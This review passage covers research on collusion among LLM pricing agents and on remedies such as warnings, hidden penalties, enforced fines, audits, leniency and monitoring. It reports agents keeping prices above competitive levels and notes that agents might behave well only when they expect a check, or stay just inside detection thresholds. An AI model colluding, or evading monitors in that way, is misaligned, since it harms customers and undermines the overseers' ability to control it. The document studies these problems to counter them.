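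Agents may fail to respond to criticism because they never see it. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same kinds of challenge under different conditions. GPT-5.4 wrote something that looked like a clarification, apology or correction in 40.9 percent of cases when it could read the challenge, and in 7.8 percent when it could not. The figure was 7.3 percent when it read a related comment of the same length that did not challenge it. A platform could therefore make peer correction more effective by showing agents the replies they receive, but this would presumably also make criticism that enforces a harmful norm more effective.

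### How much of it comes from people

Moltbook's agents are also less independent than the site's premise suggests. People write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), and some got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. An operator with 88 agents, the average, could file 88 reports from accounts with clean records, which would be a serious problem for a reliability score that treats each agent separately.

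Li estimated how many agents act without a person prompting them by checking how regularly they post, since OpenClaw agents run on a regular schedule. An agent that posts at irregular times probably has a person prompting it, although there can be other reasons. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Four accounts, apparently under common control, had written 32 percent of all comments. Manik and Wang treat every comment in their archive as the work of an autonomous agent, so we can't tell how many of the warnings they counted were a person's idea.

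## Attempts to break up collusion among agents

In the verification game, wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion, and giving them a channel that could carry the full log mostly removed the need to collude. Neither remedy suits a market. Sellers need their price history to do their job, and high prices are profitable even when the channels work well. In markets, researchers have instead tried warning sellers, fining them and adding competitors.

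### A warning, a hidden penalty and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. As before, the P1 prompt told sellers not to undermine profitability, and P2 reminded them that they would sell more at lower prices. Garra tried three interventions, with seven runs for each prompt.

One attempt added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might penalize sustained high prices. Another applied a penalty that lowered the profits shown to sellers, without telling them why. In the last, a program joined the market as a third seller and picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods. The final column shows how far a P1 seller lowered its price after its rival's price fell by 1.

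| Intervention | Competitive price | Price with P1 | Price with P2 | Response to rival (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.22 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Third seller | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.02 |

All seven P1 runs ended above the competitive price without intervention. Six did with the warning, three with the penalty and none with the third seller.

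The penalty follows an economic model of cartels by Joseph Harrington. The regulator keeps a running total of each seller's overcharges, which grows with the units sold and with how far the price exceeds 1.47. Every period it deducts a share of this total from the seller's profit, and the share rises once prices have stayed well above the competitive level for a while.

By these formulas, two sellers that kept charging 1.73 would each earn 31.2 a period from 100 potential customers and keep 26.0 after a penalty of 5.2. That is more than the 22.3 they would each earn at the competitive price, and their combined profit would be highest at a price of about 1.65. The penalty made monopoly prices unprofitable but left moderate collusion worthwhile. The agents cut their prices further than they needed to, and sellers that understood the penalty might keep theirs higher.

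P1 sellers kept following each other's prices under the warning and the penalty. The estimate was higher under the penalty, but it is too uncertain to show that they followed more closely, and Garra notes that they may simply have been adjusting together around a lower price. With the third seller, they stopped following each other. But Garra did not force any price cuts, so we don't know whether sellers in any of these markets would have punished a discount. Garra also did not remove the penalty to see whether prices rose again.

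The sellers' plans mentioned price wars about 38 times per run without an intervention, 36 times with the warning, 48 times with the penalty and 11 times with the third seller, so only the third seller clearly reduced the mentions. These rates are calculated from totals of 1,610, 503, 670 and 160 mentions. The first total appears to cover 42 runs, and each of the others 14.

Adding a seller worked best, but a regulator can't easily create a real competitor. Garra considers the penalty more practical.

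### A public rule with fines

*Institutional AI* studied markets in which two firms chose how much to make of each of two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Collusion meant dividing the market, each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. It compared firms under no rule, firms whose prompt prohibited collusion and market division, and firms under a rule that a program enforced. Each condition had 90 runs, covering three models and the three possible pairings of them.

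The enforcement program looked for four signs of collusion:

- Firms changed their quantities in the same direction at the same time.
- Their quantities stayed unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominated a product.
- A firm specialized in one product.

The program first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it for several rounds. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their fines. Each firm's prompt showed its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

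Half of the runs without a rule ended in severe market division. The written prohibition reduced that share only to 44 percent, and average collusion rose with GPT-5 Mini. Under the enforced rule, the share was 6 percent. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, argues that well-calibrated sanctions make compliance each agent's best choice whatever the agent prefers. This requires the probability of a sanction times its size to be at least the gain from colluding. We can calculate this for the earlier study that the experiment replicates, where the price of each product is 100 minus half its total quantity, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, both prices are 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm takes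 over its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of 70, it earns 1,800. A fine of 35 percent would take 630 of that, so it deters the firms only if they expect it in at least 56 percent of rounds. A fine of 100 percent would deter them if they expected it in one round in five.

Prices are not necessarily high in a divided market, however. Firms in the earlier study often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Total output of each product is then 85 and its price is 57.5, lower than under competition. Such a market would still count as collusive in the experiment, which measures collusion by specialization and market share, the same things the program fined firms for. The experiment shows that fines can change how agents behave where a written prohibition did not, but it doesn't show how much customers gained. The firms' profits fell by 16 percent under the enforced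 rule, but the fines account for part of that, and the main results do not include prices.

### How large a penalty has to be

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks for ways to adapt the remedies that governments use against human cartels. Its main evidence on the size of penalties comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024), a simulation of two platforms that set prices by Q-learning and charge both buyers and sellers, as an online marketplace might. Chica, Guo and Lerman added a penalty to the learning rule for a platform whose price was above the market average. As the penalty grew, the profit index dropped sharply and approached zero.

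This may have little to do with breaking up an enforced norm. In the standard settings, a platform values next period's profit at only 5 percent of today's. To deter a single deviation, a permanent punishment would have to reduce the platform's profit each period by 19 times what it gained from deviating. Threats that large are implausible, so something else probably kept prices high, such as the way the algorithms learned. The penalty is also part of the learning rule, so a regulator could use it only if firms let the regulator rewrite their software.

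A penalty can be too small or too large. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions may lead agents to avoid useful cooperation as well as collusion.

### One seller that ignores the arrangement

Fines come from outside the group, but a single member can also undo a high price by ignoring the threats that sustain it. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied what happens when one seller replaces its AI agent with a person who sets the price. They assume this person follows a *no-regret* strategy, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices rivals actually charged.

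In a simple example, ten sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make. Customers will pay up to 1, and the cheapest seller gets the whole market. All ten charge 1 and split the market equally, so each earns 0.1 a round. They punish undercutting severely enough that no seller could earn more by switching strategies. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy. Because of the punishment, it can still earn at most 0.1 a round on average.

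If its rivals' lowest price were above 0.50 in more than a fifth of rounds, the seller could have earned more than 0.1 by always charging 0.50. A no-regret strategy would not miss such an opportunity for long, so the rivals' lowest price can be above 0.50 in at most a fifth of rounds. By the same reasoning, it can be above 0.25 in at most two fifths. Applying this to every possible price gives a limit on the average price that customers pay:

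average price ≤ (ln N + 1)/N

Here N is the number of sellers. The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The seller keeps undercutting because that looks profitable, the others carry out their threat, and customers benefit from the price war, whether or not the seller meant to help them.

The result depends on which seller switches. The formula is exact if that seller earned no more than an equal share of the profits, and the limit is somewhat higher if it earned up to the median. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay near the monopoly level, because the others may already have been letting it undercut them. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators also pay attention to the less profitable sellers.

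This also depends on the other sellers keeping their old strategies. If they notice that a person has taken over and adapt, the price can stay close to 1 regardless of the number of sellers. Language models might well adapt, since they can read the price history and change their plans. The model's market is also harsher than most real ones, where a seller that charges slightly more keeps some customers.

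Several no-regret sellers keep prices down more reliably than one. With M of them, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This limit holds however the remaining sellers behave or adapt.

### Deciding which seller to penalize

A regulator could audit sellers to check that they price in this way. Hartline and colleagues worked out such a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). The test requires the stricter no-swap-regret property, because sellers can collude even when each earns at least as much as it would have from the best single price. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' earlier example, seller B tossed a coin each round to choose between 10 and 4.90, and seller A learned to charge 9.99. A's average price is higher, so a fine for high prices would fall mainly on A, even though B's behaviour makes 9.99 the best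 price for A.

The audit would pick out B instead. B earned an average of 2.45 a round but could have earned 9.98 by undercutting A every time, whereas A had no better price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) makes this argument in reply to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. The test guarantees competitive prices only if both sellers pass it, so checking one seller is not enough. The regulator doesn't need to know the sellers' costs, because the test checks whether a seller's prices fit some plausible cost. The 2025 paper points out that a seller can therefore pass by pretending its costs are higher than they are.

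It is usually harder to decide which agent is responsible. For instance, a price log could not have shown which of Tran and Yu's two sellers charging 2.00 would have punished a price cut. Idowu and colleagues add that investigators can rarely trace a joint outcome to a particular part of an agent's training, and that a firm may be fined even if it never programmed its agent to collude.

Even when a regulator identifies the right agent, its owner can replace it with a slightly altered copy with a clean record. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standard agent IDs and model registries to make this harder. An ID would show whose agent charged a price, but not whether that agent was enforcing the price or complying with it.

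### Protecting the seller that cuts first

Competition authorities often rely on cartel members to expose each other. The European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. GB eye received immunity in the poster case for the same reason. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering similar leniency to the first agent that leaves a collusive arrangement and hands over its logs.

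Banerjee proposed a rule for pricing algorithms in 2023. A regulator promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. In the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting earned 18 once and 4 in every later period, while keeping the price high earned 10 per period. If the regulator adds 6 in each of those later periods, the seller earns 18 and then 10, which is more than it would earn by keeping its price high. Both sellers know this, so each wants to cut first. In theory, prices become competitive straight away and the regulator never pays anything.

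This remedy targets the threat of retaliation, so it would do nothing about a price that stays high from habit. The regulator must also be able to tell retaliation from ordinary price-matching, or the payments could subsidize normal competition. Agents that learn only from their profits can't learn from a promised payment that nobody ever makes, though a language model could read about the promise.

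Sellers might also take turns colluding and defecting to collect the money. If leniency depends on a report instead of a price cut, agents may accuse innocent rivals, a problem that Ye and Steinhardt's reliability score addresses. An agent may also collude without knowing it, as when a Q-learner charges the price with the highest entry in its table. Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents might learn to recognize and punish those that leave, but they cite no experiment that shows this.

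### Changing what sellers know about each other

Sellers can't punish a price cut that they can't see. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others find out, whereas in an open auction the others can respond at once. To limit what competitors knew about each other's pricing, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing possible future price increases. Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms delay or combine the figures they give agents, or change the names agents trade under, so that agents cannot keep track of each other.

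These measures can harm the customers they are meant to protect, because a shop that hides its prices from rivals usually also hides them from shoppers who want to compare. Agents that work together on legitimate tasks may also need the messages and shared records that a platform takes away. Even without messages or shared records, agents might signal to each other through the timing of their actions.

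New entrants avoid that problem. When Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012, the three established phone companies had all avoided low-cost plans. They responded by launching cheap brands of their own. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms do something similar by regularly introducing new agents or reshuffling existing ones. Calvano and colleagues' experiments give this some support. Their Q-learners' profits collapsed when they were re-paired with unfamiliar rivals, but most of the loss disappeared as the agents kept learning, so a platform would have to reshuffle its agents faster than they adapt. Idowu and colleagues also suggest using a variety of models, but sellers in the mixed markets described earlier often colluded as much as identical ones.

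Monitoring supports most of these remedies. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to log agents' messages, actions and changes to shared memory, and to audit some agents at random so that agents can't behave well only when they expect a check. The logs can show that agents made an agreement, but if they made none, an auditor still has to determine whether they coordinated or just reasoned similarly.

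### Who decides what counts as harm

All of these remedies except the stubborn seller give some authority power over the agents. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues consider what safeguards that power needs. They argue that agents which are well behaved individually can still cause harm together, so researchers should test them along with the rules that govern them. They recommend institutions that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than simply more punishment. Without such institutions, punishments may set off further punishments and leave the group unable to recover.

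The enforced rule in the Cournot markets had some of these qualities. Firms could see the rule and their own status, fines grew with repeated violations, and the program refused 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. Recovery was less common, with 30 credits granted compared with 427 fines.

A cartel's punishments can also be proportionate and reversible. The price wars between Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, for example, ended after a few periods. Making sanctions milder or easier to recover from therefore does not protect outsiders. Protecting them depends mostly on whether the rules are legitimate, which the Cournot experiment did not test because its designers wrote the rule themselves. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe that humans should have a say in the values built into these institutions as long as humans bear the consequences.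 *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise calls for legitimate human authority over the group's objectives and acceptable risks, and proposes experiments that compare different sets of rules.

Even a legitimate enforcer needs a reliable test for harm. The Cournot program would have fined firms that made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, even though customers were paying less than under competition. Pushing those firms to diversify could also shift production to the firm with higher costs. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just within fixed thresholds, so the test could miss real collusion as well as punish harmless behaviour. Competition law mostly looks for an agreement instead of judging harm from prices, but this misses agents that collude without agreeing to.

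The enforcer may also gain from the conduct it is supposed to stop. Suppose a marketplace takes a percentage of every sale in the two-seller pricing game. When the sellers raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.78, fewer customers buy, but total revenue rises by about 6 percent, and so does the marketplace's commission. The marketplace would have little reason to look hard for collusion. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who operate agents not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors review the system. The auditors would still depend on the marketplace for its records, and human regulators who work with one industry for years can come to share its assumptions. Rotating regulators may help, though each replacement has to learn the market.
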